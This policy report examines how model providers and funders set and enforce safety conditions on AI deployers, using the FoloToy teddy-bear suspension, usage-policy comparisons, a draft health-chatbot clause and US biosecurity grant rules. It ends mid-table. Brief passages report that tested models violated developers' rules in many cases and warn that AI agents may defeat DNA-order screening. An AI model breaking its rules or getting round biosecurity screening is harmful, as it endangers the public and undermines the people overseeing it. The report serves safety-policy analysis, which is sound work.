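# Grant and access conditions as a means of making AI deployers follow safety practices

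## Who sets conditions on AI deployers, and why deployers accept them

Most organisations that build products on artificial intelligence use a model that someone else trained, which they either rent from the developer or download. Some pay for the work with a grant. Whoever supplies the model or the money can set safety conditions, which are things the recipient must do or not do to receive or keep a grant, a licence or access to a model. Research funders and health donors set conditions in this way long before AI companies did.

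A provider is a company that offers an AI model to others under a licence or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model the provider runs. A funder is a public body, foundation or company that gives money, computing time or model credits for a stated purpose. A deployer is an organisation that puts the model into a product or service for other people to use.

### From the model to the family

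In 2025 the Singapore toymaker FoloToy sold a plush bear called Kumma for US$99. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o to converse, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Researchers from the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, found that it would explain how to find and light matches and would talk at length about sex. Veltman reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises people under 18. FoloToy took all its AI toys off sale and announced a safety audit. By late November the bear was on sale again at the same price, and FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform of the Chinese company ByteDance, as the source of the chatbot, according to The Star's *AI teddy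 back on the market* (2025).

OpenAI's condition was part of its contract with FoloToy. A provider's usage policy, often called an acceptable use policy, is its binding list of prohibited uses and required safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that these rules apply to every developer on the API. A family that buys a FoloToy bear deals with the toymaker, so the policy protects the child only if the toymaker follows it when building the toy, or if someone notices that it hasn't, as PIRG did.

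A provider can also act earlier by vetting applicants, which means checking their identity, purpose and safeguards before giving them access. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that PIRG later tested the sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. If FoloToy had sold its talking module to other toy brands, OpenAI would have needed a flow-down clause to apply its conditions to them. Such a clause requires the recipient to impose the same condition on its own customers or subcontractors.

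Suppose a small company sells clinics a tool that drafts patient notes, rents its model through a cloud platform and pays for its first trial with a public grant. The funder, the cloud platform and the model's developer can each set conditions on the company, and those conditions may differ. Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 model developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and noted that cloud platforms have their own policies, which do not fully match those of the developers whose models they carry.

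### What each supplier can take away

A condition is worth about as much as the thing its holder can withdraw. There are four common instruments.

| Instrument | Holder | What the holder can withdraw | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder | The next payment, or unspent credits | At the next payment date; recovering money already paid may need a court |
| API contract | Provider | The service | Within minutes |
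| Model licence | Provider that releases the model's files | The legal right to use the model | A court, if the deployer refuses to stop |
| Trusted access | Provider | Extra capabilities; the ordinary service can continue | Within minutes |

The speed of enforcement depends mostly on where the model runs. Under an API contract, the provider's own machines answer every request, so the provider can technically disable an account within minutes without anyone's help, though the contract may promise notice first. Klyman found that usage policies typically authorise disabling accounts, along with milder steps such as capping the number of queries. A customer that is wrongly cut off has to go to court, and its product is down in the meantime.

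A provider cannot cut off access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters (its weights) and run it without the provider. If the provider ends the licence, the deployer still has the files and the product keeps working. To enforce the licence, the provider must find out about the breach, which is hard when the model runs on someone else's machines, and then sue. Klyman explains why such a suit might fail. These licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model at all. Some legal scholars also argue that the licences do not require a licensee to enforce the restrictions against the next user who receives the model from it, and that the developer cannot sue that user directly.

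A funder has the most influence over a grant recipient before all the money has been paid. After the last instalment, the funder can rely only on the recipient's hope of another grant and, if the agreement allows it, a claim for repayment. A grant of model credits works more like an API contract, because whoever runs the credit account can freeze it.

Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Losing it hurts less than losing the service altogether, so a provider may be more willing to revoke it.

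### Why deployers accept

The obvious reason deployers accept conditions is that they depend on their suppliers. A product built on a rented model stops working when access ends, and a small company seldom has a replacement ready. How much this matters depends on how hard it is to switch, which involves rewriting the instructions that steer the model, testing the product again and signing a new contract. Switching seems to have been easy for FoloToy, which replaced its supplier within about two weeks, if its website was accurate. A firm that had tested a clinical tool on one particular model would probably need much longer because it would have to repeat the tests. Displacement occurs when a deployer switches to a supplier, model or place where the condition does not apply and continues the risky activity there.

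Model developers also depend on deployers. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that deployers bring developers their users and revenue, and urged deployers to use that influence when they negotiate contracts. They meant deployers collectively, and a single toymaker has little such influence.

Legal risk matters even where enforcement is doubtful. Klyman expects private companies to comply with open-weight licences because non-compliance exposes them to legal risk, and expects much less effect on the average individual user. This is a plausible judgement about how company lawyers behave, but no measurements support it. Some licences add a financial reason to comply. Meta's Llama licences require the licensee to indemnify Meta, covering its costs if a third party brings a claim over the licensee's use. Legal caution may also lead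 a company's lawyers to recommend a model without restrictions instead.

The effect of reputation is harder to isolate. FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that the company withdrew its toys after PIRG raised its concerns, but OpenAI suspended the company at around the same time, as Futurism's *Bear Market* recounts. The case therefore cannot show whether bad publicity or the loss of the model led FoloToy to withdraw the toys.

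Deployers also often accept conditions because they lose nothing by doing so. Klyman observes that most users have no interest in producing what a usage policy forbids. A company that drafts patient notes, for example, gives up nothing by promising not to write malware, so its agreement is weak evidence that the policy changed anything. Conditions that require work, such as age checks, human review and incident logs, are a better test because they cost money, and a deployer can agree to them and then skimp.

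### Why suppliers set conditions

Suppliers say they set conditions to prevent harm, and that explanation has some merit. Developers rely partly on their own usage policies when they filter training data and train models to refuse requests. A contract can go further than these refusals, because a model that answers one request at a time often cannot identify its audience. A deployer knows when its product is a toy, and the supplier can set rules for toys.

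The content of the policies suggests other motives. Klyman sorted the prohibitions in the 30 developers' policies, as of April 2024, into 127 categories. More than 40 concern content that may be illegal, which is consistent with wanting to limit liability. Misinformation appears in 26 policies, while 21 explicitly prohibit material that harms or sexually exploits children. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. That inference is somewhat weak, because all 30 policies ban illegal content in general terms and so already cover child abuse material. The commercial motive is clearer, since 22 of the 30 policies contain a rule that mainly protects the provider's market. Sixteen forbid customers to build a competing service, and another six forbid training other models on the model's output.

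Klyman also argues that usage policies shift responsibility from the developer to the user, who is often in a poor position to take it on. The same is true of small deployers. FoloToy could choose how to present the bear and what instructions to give the model, but it could not retrain GPT-4o. OpenAI, meanwhile, could not know what every customer was selling unless it asked or checked. Each company controlled part of the risk, so a condition that makes only one of them responsible will leave some of that risk unaddressed.

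Some models come with no use restrictions. Mistral's usage policy prohibits 38 uses by Klyman's count, but the company released its Mixtral-8x7B model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that restricts no particular use. xAI released Grok-1 under the same licence. A developer may choose such a licence so that safety researchers can attack the model freely, or to attract as many commercial users as possible, since restrictions put some of them off.

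Funders give money for a purpose and answer to taxpayers, donors or shareholders for the result, so they have reason to care how the recipient does the work. They seldom compete with the recipient, whereas a deployer may suspect a provider of setting conditions to hold back a competitor.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act makes usage policies part of the documentation that providers of general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) must prepare for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Providers must also keep this documentation current (European Commission, *Article 53*, official text as of 27 July 2026). Its minimum contents include the licence and "the acceptable use policies applicable" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XII*). The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission can enforce it, including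 through fines, from 2 August 2026, but models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The later deadline applies to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

Under the Act, a company like FoloToy is a "downstream provider", not a "deployer". The Act uses "deployer" only for those who use an AI system in a professional capacity, such as the clinic with its note-taking tool.

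Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution and the weights are public. The exemption does not cover models that the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A licence with many prohibitions may not qualify for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, free "usage" means that the provider does not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use, though some restrictions are allowed, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

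Article 53 does not require providers to enforce the usage policy, so a provider could give every customer a strict policy, never suspend anyone, and still comply. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk under the Act, and they may use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they do. Measure 5.1 of the Code, as worded in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits signatories to appropriate safety mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle". The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists monitoring and phased access among the examples. A provider might enforce its usage policy as one such mitigation. But systemic risk means harm on the scale of the Union's market or public safety, so harm from one toymaker's bear would hardly count.

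China went further in its Interim Measures for generative AI, adopted in July 2023, which require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, such as by warning them, limiting functions or suspending service. Klyman contrasts this with the voluntary commitments that American companies made to their government, which call for public reporting of appropriate and inappropriate uses but leave enforcement to the company. The Chinese duty covers only illegal conduct, so providers still decide whether to set and enforce stricter rules.

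Under the European duty, a deployer whose provider complies cannot claim that it never saw the rules. It will learn less about how the provider applies them. Annex XII does not require a record of suspensions, and Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues scored ten developers on the transparency of their usage policies. The average was 44 per cent, OpenAI scored highest at 80 per cent, and none of the ten gave users a way to seek redress.

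### How to judge a condition

The first question is whether deployers change their practices, which neither a signed policy nor a suspension shows. For the bear, the evidence would come from repeating the PIRG conversations with the version that came back on sale.

A condition can work perfectly on one supplier's customers without reducing total harm to the public. After OpenAI stopped supplying FoloToy's bear, the bear remained on the market with a replacement chatbot. The suspension didn't determine how that chatbot behaves or how many bears FoloToy sold, and whether children were safer afterwards depends on both.

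The provider pays for monitoring and loses a customer when it enforces its conditions, while the deployer pays for safeguards and loses sales when its access stops. Users may lose privacy, since enforcement often means that the provider reads more of what they type. Researchers who probe a model for faults can lose their accounts for breaking the rules they are testing. The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test for or report problems in good faith and within stated rules. Research that Klyman cites found that none of seven major developers with usage policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

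## Writing a safety condition for API customers

A usage policy can forbid a use or require the deployer to add a safeguard, test its product, keep records or report problems. Providers mostly write prohibitions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective 12 November 2026, contain dozens of prohibitions and fewer required safeguards. Neither policy requires deployers to keep records, hand over test results or report incidents.

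### Four kinds of clause

A prohibition names something the deployer may not do. For example, OpenAI bans using its services for "real money gambling". The provider has a fair chance of detecting a breach because it will receive messages about bets from a casino's chatbot.

A provider can allow a use on the condition that the customer adds a safeguard. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. It also requires a qualified person to review certain health, legal or financial advice before the recipient sees it. OpenAI forbids exposing minors to age-inappropriate content, and Anthropic refers customers who make products for minors to separate guidelines.

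Anthropic's new rules for hardware come closest to requiring deployers to test. A deployer that connects a model to machinery "should assess and understand" what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and how much control the deployer keeps. That "should" is weaker than the "must" in the neighbouring rules, and the deployer does not have to record the assessment or show it to anyone.

Both companies invite users to report problems but do not require them to. The companies themselves commit to reporting any child sexual abuse material they detect to the authorities. Private contracts may impose stricter duties. OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions to some of its rules after reviewing their safeguards and compliance commitments, and it may require written terms in return.

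### A health chatbot under the four big providers

For example, a ten-person company might offer adults a health chatbot. Users ask how statins work, what their doctor meant by "stage 2 hypertension", and whether they should halve a dose because they feel dizzy.

Anthropic lets the chatbot answer the statin question without a reviewer because the answer is general information that isn't applied to the user's own circumstances. The chatbot may also explain the hypertension diagnosis, since a qualified person has already made it. The dose question needs a reviewer because advice on starting, stopping or adjusting a medicine is a "High-risk AI Recommendation" under the policy, as are diagnosis and the interpretation of a person's symptoms or test results. A qualified person must review the answer before the user sees it and must have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs relevant training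 or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the advice. The user must also be told that AI helped to produce it.

A chatbot that answers dose questions within seconds cannot meet this rule. The company must either hold such messages for a clinician or make the chatbot decline them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the change as a clarification of its requirements for areas such as health and finance. The earlier *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing output and exempted dealings between businesses. Under the new text, the requirements depend on whether the advice or decision concerns a particular individual.

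OpenAI's shorter rule forbids tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The tool may not claim professional credentials, and a human must review high-stakes actions in medicine before the software carries them out. The deployer has to decide what "appropriate involvement" means. A clinician could read every answer, or write the chatbot's instructions once and check a sample each month. Local law determines whether advice on a dose requires a licence. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation but has no general rule that a chatbot must introduce itself as an AI.

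The comparison has to rely on an older source for Google and Meta. Klyman recorded in April 2024 that both restricted legal and financial advice, and Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model listed unqualified medical advice among the risks its training was meant to reduce. Google disclosed that it had never taken an enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. These entries are more than two years old, so they don't show what either company requires of a health chatbot today.

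Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks the deployer for evidence that a clinician reviewed anything. Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications in advance, but it then switched to automated and manual monitoring. Monitoring API traffic shows the provider the draft answer its model produced, but not whether a nurse read and approved it, because that happens in the deployer's own software.

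### How widely policies differed, and who bears the responsibility

The policies of 2024 differed from one another much more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies differ on health advice. Klyman counted 127 restrictions, treating two prohibitions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, contained 6. Only eight policies restricted medical advice, and only four prohibited content that encourages eating disorders.

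The differences matter to anyone who works with several models, even though every policy also bans illegal content in general terms. Klyman compared Anthropic's policy with those of the six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service carried, and each agreed with Anthropic's on less than 60 per cent of the 127 categories. A company that replaced the model behind its health chatbot could easily have moved from a supplier that restricted medical advice to one whose policy didn't mention it.

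Klyman objects that usage policies shift responsibility to users, and self-harm is the clearest example. A ban on self-harm content makes sense for someone who spreads such material online, but it also puts a vulnerable person who asks the chatbot for help in breach of contract. Klyman sees the same pattern in social media, where platforms hold individuals responsible for posts that the platforms' algorithms amplify.

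Some lawyers read OpenAI's clause on professional advice in a similar way. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note on the October 2025 wording, points out that the tools would still answer medical and legal questions and describes the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen defends some of this shift in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, arguing that people have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their doctor. Her point is stronger for companies than for patients, because a company that sells health advice chose that business and can hire a clinician, while a patient usually cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

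OpenAI's 2026 wording moves in that direction. The rule previously prohibited the "provision of tailored advice", which could be read to cover a person asking about their own medicine. It now prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, so the duty falls mainly on deployers.

Klyman expects companies to be legally cautious, so even weakly enforced policies could influence them. Company lawyers would read the new terms and tell the product team what has to change. Eight days before Anthropic's policy took effect, the law firm Marks & Clerk published *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), which advised companies building on Claude to consider whether their own terms of use cover customer behaviour that could put them in breach. This shows that deployers' advisers have noticed the clauses, but not that any deployer changed its product. A requirement must also be clear enough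 for lawyers to understand before they can pass it on.

### Why vague clauses fail

Suppose the provider's clause requires a health chatbot to have "appropriate safeguards". The company adds a line telling users to see a doctor and considers that appropriate, but the provider's reviewer thinks only a clinician's approval would be enough. No fact about the product can settle the disagreement, so neither side can prove whether the company complied.

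The provider can still cut off the company's access. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect people or its service. But if the clause is vague, nobody can predict when the provider will use that power. A careful deployer may spend too much on precautions or drop a useful feature, while a careless one does very little unless someone objects. Two reviewers at the same provider could also treat identical products differently.

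Broad nouns cause the same problem as soft adjectives. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses that risk death or bodily harm, including the operation of "heavy machinery", but didn't define the term. Klyman notes that a robotics company using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands might have been in breach. Anthropic's 2026 rules address a similar worry more precisely. They list the physical actions Anthropic considers dangerous and require someone who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model's output, must also enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose. An inspector can check all of these requirements by looking at the machine.

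Precise rules can also have effects that the drafter didn't intend. Anthropic's list of high-risk medical advice includes interpreting a person's symptoms to triage them. Read literally, this requires a clinician to approve a message that tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. The policy exempts fixed rules under which the model exercises no judgement about the individual. That may cover an automatic warning, but the exemption looks doubtful if the model decides when to show the warning. The drafter can fix this with one sentence once somebody notices it, but nobody will notice every such case in advance. That is a good reason to keep a general clause for harms that the specific clauses miss.

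### How many rules a test can score

A clause can be clear and still be impossible to test by talking to the chatbot. To measure how often this happens, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven public documents. They asked three AI models from different companies whether an AI assistant could comply with or violate each obligation in a single response or a single use of a tool. At least two of the three models answered yes for 489 obligations (48.8 per cent).

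| Type of document | Obligations | Share that a single response can satisfy or violate |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' specifications for their models | 572 | 68.0% |
| AI transparency laws | 62 | 32.3% |
| Rules on financial firms' conduct | 181 | 25.4% |
| Analytical reports from the Bank for International Settlements | 163 | 16.0% |

Regulation scores low because it mostly binds firms. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A single reply may contain the disclosure, but a reader can't tell from it whether the firm met its design duty. Rhodes and Singer predicted that 60 to 90 per cent of Article 50's obligations would pass their filter, but 39.3 per cent did.

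An obligation that fails the filter may still be easy to check in another way. For example, a log can show that a clinician approved an answer, even though the chatbot's reply can't. The percentages therefore describe only what a tester can score from replies, which is narrower than what a provider can enforce.

The filter also makes mistakes. A human expert who did not know the models' verdicts reviewed 60 of the obligations and accepted 23 of the 30 that the models had accepted and 11 of the 30 that they had rejected. The models were too strict especially with developers' specifications. Correcting for the errors raises the share for those documents to 82 per cent and halves the share for the analytical reports to 8 per cent. One expert's review of 60 items is too little evidence for exact figures, but the gap between developers' documents and regulation is too large for these errors to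 explain.

The 68 per cent does not carry over to usage policies, because developers' specifications describe how a model should behave, while a usage policy sets rules for customers. Of the eleven documents, the closest to a usage policy is a 25-rule acceptable use policy from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share security information. The test included eleven of those rules.

To test each rule, Rhodes and Singer wrote four questions: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. Another AI model judged the answers. On the same 40 answers from GPT-4o to questions about the strictest rules in OpenAI's own specification, one judge found 9 violations, another 14 and a third 17, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed from judge to judge. If a contract requires "95 per cent compliance" without naming the judge,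 the result therefore depends partly on which judge is used.

These results also bear on Klyman's argument about responsibility, because a deployer can't assume that the model it uses will follow even the developer's rules. GPT-4o violated the strictest rules in 41.5 per cent of a matched set of tests, and the newer GPT-5.5 still violated them in 31.7 per cent.

Testing one policy at a time understates how often a chatbot makes errors. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 cases from working chatbots and found that 47.6 per cent involved more than one of the organisation's policies. In tests built around 30 invented companies, five models made errors on 2.4 to 4.2 per cent of questions that involved a single policy, and on 15.9 to 49.3 per cent when one answer had to satisfy several of the same policies. These are not the error rates of ordinary use, because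 the researchers chose difficult combinations and used an automated judge. But when they tried the method on three real municipal chatbots, 44 of 90 answers failed.

Liu and colleagues also offer a useful format for a contractual test. They give each question a written list of what the answer must include and what it must avoid. For example, if one policy permits product descriptions and another forbids personal medical advice, the answer to a question involving both must describe the product without giving the advice. The scorer checks the answer against the list and does not have to interpret the policies again.

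### Rewriting "must have appropriate safeguards"

A provider could replace the vague clause for the health chatbot with something like this:

> The chatbot must not give a user a diagnosis, or advice on changing a medicine or dose, unless a clinician licensed where the user lives has approved that answer. The fixed emergency message in Annex A needs no approval. Before launch, and before any change to the model or its instructions goes live, the deployer must ask the chatbot the 100 questions in Annex A, and a licensed clinician who did not build the product must score each answer against the lists in that Annex. The chatbot passes if none of the 60 questions about a user's own condition produces an unapproved diagnosis or change of medicine, all 20 emergencies produce the emergency message, and at least 18 of the 20 general questions receive a useful answer. The deployer must keep the answers,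 scores, model version and approval log for two years, and send them to the provider within five working days of a request. If the chatbot fails after launch, or an unapproved answer reaches a user, the clinical lead named on the account must switch off answers about users' own conditions within 24 hours and keep them off until the chatbot passes.

The first paragraph follows Anthropic's distinction between general information and personal advice, and settles the question about ambulances. Without the general questions, a chatbot could pass by refusing everything. Rhodes and Singer warn that their own compliance score has this weakness, because it leaves out questions the model declines to answer.

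The pass mark of zero failures in 60 questions rules out, with roughly 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 5 per cent. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer to a share *p* of such questions has a (1 − *p*)^60 chance of passing, which is still about 5 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent. Ruling out failure rates above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 questions. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble what users really ask and that the deployer hasn't tuned the chatbot to them, so the provider should replace some questions each time.

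Even so, the test would stop many products. The best model in the study by Liu and colleagues made errors on 15.9 per cent of the combined questions, and a chatbot with that failure rate would have almost no chance of passing. The comparison is rough because the study also counted answers that withheld permitted information as errors. Still, it suggests that a deployer will need something beyond good instructions, such as a separate filter that catches questions about doses before the model answers them.

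### What each addition costs a small deployer

The estimates below assume that the clinician needs two minutes to score a test answer and three minutes to approve a real one, and that the chatbot receives 200 personal questions a day.

| Addition | Cost to the ten-person company |
|---|---|
| Test | A little over three hours of a clinician's time per round; about 40 hours a year if the company changes the chatbot monthly |
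| Pass mark | Extra engineering and delayed releases, and possibly the loss of the feature |
| Record | Little for storage; more for protecting a log of what users wrote about their health |
| Deadline | Someone who can switch the feature off at weekends and on holidays |
| Responsible person | A clinician on the payroll or on a retainer, who may want insurance before accepting the role |
| Approval of personal answers | Ten hours of a clinician's time every day |

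The clinician reviews in the last row cost more than everything else in the table, and a deployer that follows Anthropic's current policy already pays for them. The test and the records add fairly little. They mainly make it harder for a company to promise reviews and then skip them, so they will seem expensive mainly to companies that had planned to do that. A company that cannot afford the reviews can limit its chatbot to general information. This removes the daily cost, but users with dose questions then have to look elsewhere for answers.

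An automated judge would reduce the hours spent on scoring. Rhodes and Singer's method needs one request to the chatbot and one to the judge for each question, so 100 questions take 200 requests. The clause would have to name the judge's exact version, and a clinician should still check a sample of its verdicts. The provider could save small deployers more time by writing Annex A itself, because the same questions would serve most of the health chatbots on its API.

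## Setting and enforcing conditions on grants

A funder could make passing the health chatbot's test a condition of a grant and hold back money until the chatbot passes. Unlike an API provider, the funder doesn't run the model or see the product's traffic, so it depends on what the recipient signs, reports and shows to auditors. American funding for the life sciences has the most developed safety conditions of this kind.

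The current US funding conditions on high-risk biological research go back to the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order issued on 5 May. The order targets dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment. It called for a new funding policy within 120 days. The United States Government issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July, more than ten months late.

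### What the recipient promises before any money moves

Under the July policy, the lead researcher must decide before applying whether the project meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research, and attest to the answer in writing. A designated official at the university or company then certifies that the application is accurate.

A project that meets the definition of dangerous research gets no federal money. If the researcher thinks a project might meet the definition, the researcher and an internal committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides.

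This process depends on the researcher's own first answer, because a project wrongly labelled harmless skips the expert review unless the agency spots the mistake. The definition says a project has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and two virologists could easily and honestly disagree about whether a project meets that standard.

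The recipient then signs the award. The 2025 order requires four terms in every life-science contract or grant:

- The recipient agrees that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it does not run, join or fund dangerous gain-of-function research, or certain risky research abroad.
- A researcher's violation may count as a violation by the employer.
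- A violation may lead to immediate loss of current funding and up to five years' ineligibility for federal life-science money.

The July policy repeats three of these terms in its list for new awards but leaves out the certification. It also keeps the order's provisions in effect, at least until the agencies issue their guidance.

The word "material" matters under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a laboratory technician could sue over fraud that auditors had missed. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), however, the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a requirement material just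 by calling it material. If an agency keeps paying recipients that it knows are in breach, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material, so a funder that never enforces its safety condition weakens its own case.

### Paying in stages

Suppose a funder gives the ten-person health chatbot company £200,000 in four payments.

| The funder pays when | Payment | Still unpaid afterwards |
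|---|---|---|
| The company signs | £60,000 | £140,000 |
| The chatbot passes the pre-launch test | £80,000 | £60,000 |
| The company hands over six months of clinicians' approval logs | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| The funder accepts the final report | £20,000 | £0 |

The schedule works well up to launch, because the company can't collect the largest payment without passing the test. After launch, when the chatbot is answering real patients, the funder has only £60,000 left to withhold. On the earlier estimate, clinicians' reviews take ten hours a day, which costs £800 at £80 an hour. A company that skipped them would save £60,000 in 75 days, and about £144,000 over the six months that the logs must cover.

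The remaining payments are therefore too small to make the reviews worthwhile on financial grounds alone. The funder could include the cost of the reviews in the grant and pay for them monthly, based on the logs.

If the funder holds back more money, though, a small company that fails the test for honest technical reasons may not be able to afford to fix the chatbot. The funder can set aside part of the grant for repairs and release it after a failed test, provided the company doesn't launch in the meantime.

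### Reports and audits

Under the July policy, if a recipient's work may have turned into dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop at once and notify the internal committee, the designated official and the agency within 24 hours. The committee checks at least once a year whether researchers are following an approved risk plan. Institutions must also tell their main federal funder each year about dangerous or potentially dangerous research that others fund.

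The main check on researchers who declare their work harmless is an audit. The national review body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of these negative attestations each year. If it audits the full 25%, a researcher who files one false attestation has a one in four chance of being audited, and one who files three has a 58% chance that at least one is audited. The policy sets no minimum, so the review body could audit none. Auditors who start from a written proposal may also notice that it is mislabelled but miss an experiment it never mentioned.

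Federal auditors mostly check how grant money was spent. In June 2026, the health department's inspector general announced a series of audits on whether recipients of grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had spent them according to the award terms and federal rules. The inspector general has three projects under way and expects to finish in the 2028 financial year, according to Harvard Medical School's research office. A deployer that misused its approval logs in 2026 might have spent the whole grant before an audit on that timetable reached it.

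### Sanctions

A funder can delay a payment, refuse to cover particular costs, demand money back, end the grant or exclude the recipient from future grants. NIH, for example, does not consider an application to be the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it. If NIH discovers the AI's role after making the award, it can disallow costs, withhold future awards, suspend all or part of the grant or terminate it. It can also refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

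The July policy allows suspension, termination and the five-year exclusion, but it leaves the choice to the agency. A researcher who fails "to recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous work can lose funding. The agency can therefore punish honest mistakes as well as lies, which gives people a reason to hide incidents.

The deterrent effect of a ban on federal funding also depends on the recipient's size. For a ten-person company that lives on one grant, five years without federal money could mean closure. A large university may hold hundreds of federal grants, and excluding it because of one laboratory would stop cancer research and much other work unrelated to the breach. An agency will probably hesitate to do that, and the university's lawyers know it. A smaller penalty that the agency is willing to use, such as delaying the laboratory's next payment, could deter more breaches.

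Recipients can also lose funding after complying with every condition. Since October 2025, NIH's new awards have included a term that lets the agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities, as far as the law allows. A deployer deciding whether to hire a clinician for a three-year project has to consider that the funding may end before the project does. The term also weakens the safety condition, because complying with it no longer protects the grant.

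### Buying DNA only from suppliers that screen orders

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that manufacture a sequence from a text file. A supplier can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. American law mostly doesn't require suppliers to do this, so the government puts the condition on their customers.

The 2024 framework made federal life-science funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Buyers had to check that suppliers complied from 26 April 2025, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which also lists suppliers that attest to compliance.

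The buyer's duty is simple, but its effectiveness depends on how reliable the supplier's attestation is. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, calls the industry's voluntary screening "largely an honor system" and warns that suppliers who skip it may win the order. Gammack is part of a synthesis company that already screens, so mandatory screening would put the same burden on its competitors. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since screening does cost money and delay orders.

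The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new system. Recipients of federal life-science funding, and their subrecipients, must buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and screening software with simulated attacks. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

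This design requires much less of the researcher than the gain-of-function rules do. A biologist only has to buy from a supplier on a list, rather than predict what an experiment might produce. An auditor can compare the laboratory's invoices with the same list. NIST and the suppliers do the difficult technical work once for thousands of customers.

The condition still binds only buyers who take federal money. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to extend the requirement to everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the rule's reach abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the same screening. Both could be right, since a supplier's incentive depends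 on how much of its business comes from federally funded laboratories.

Technical change may also undermine the rule. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a funder that has long supported screening. They warn that new ways to assemble genomes from short fragments make gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless someone updates them. They aim for 90 per cent of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, which is a better measure of success than the number of suppliers that have signed a form.

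### What is in force in late 2026

Both sets of rules are in transition. The table shows the position at NIH on 24 November 2026.

| Rule | Position | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
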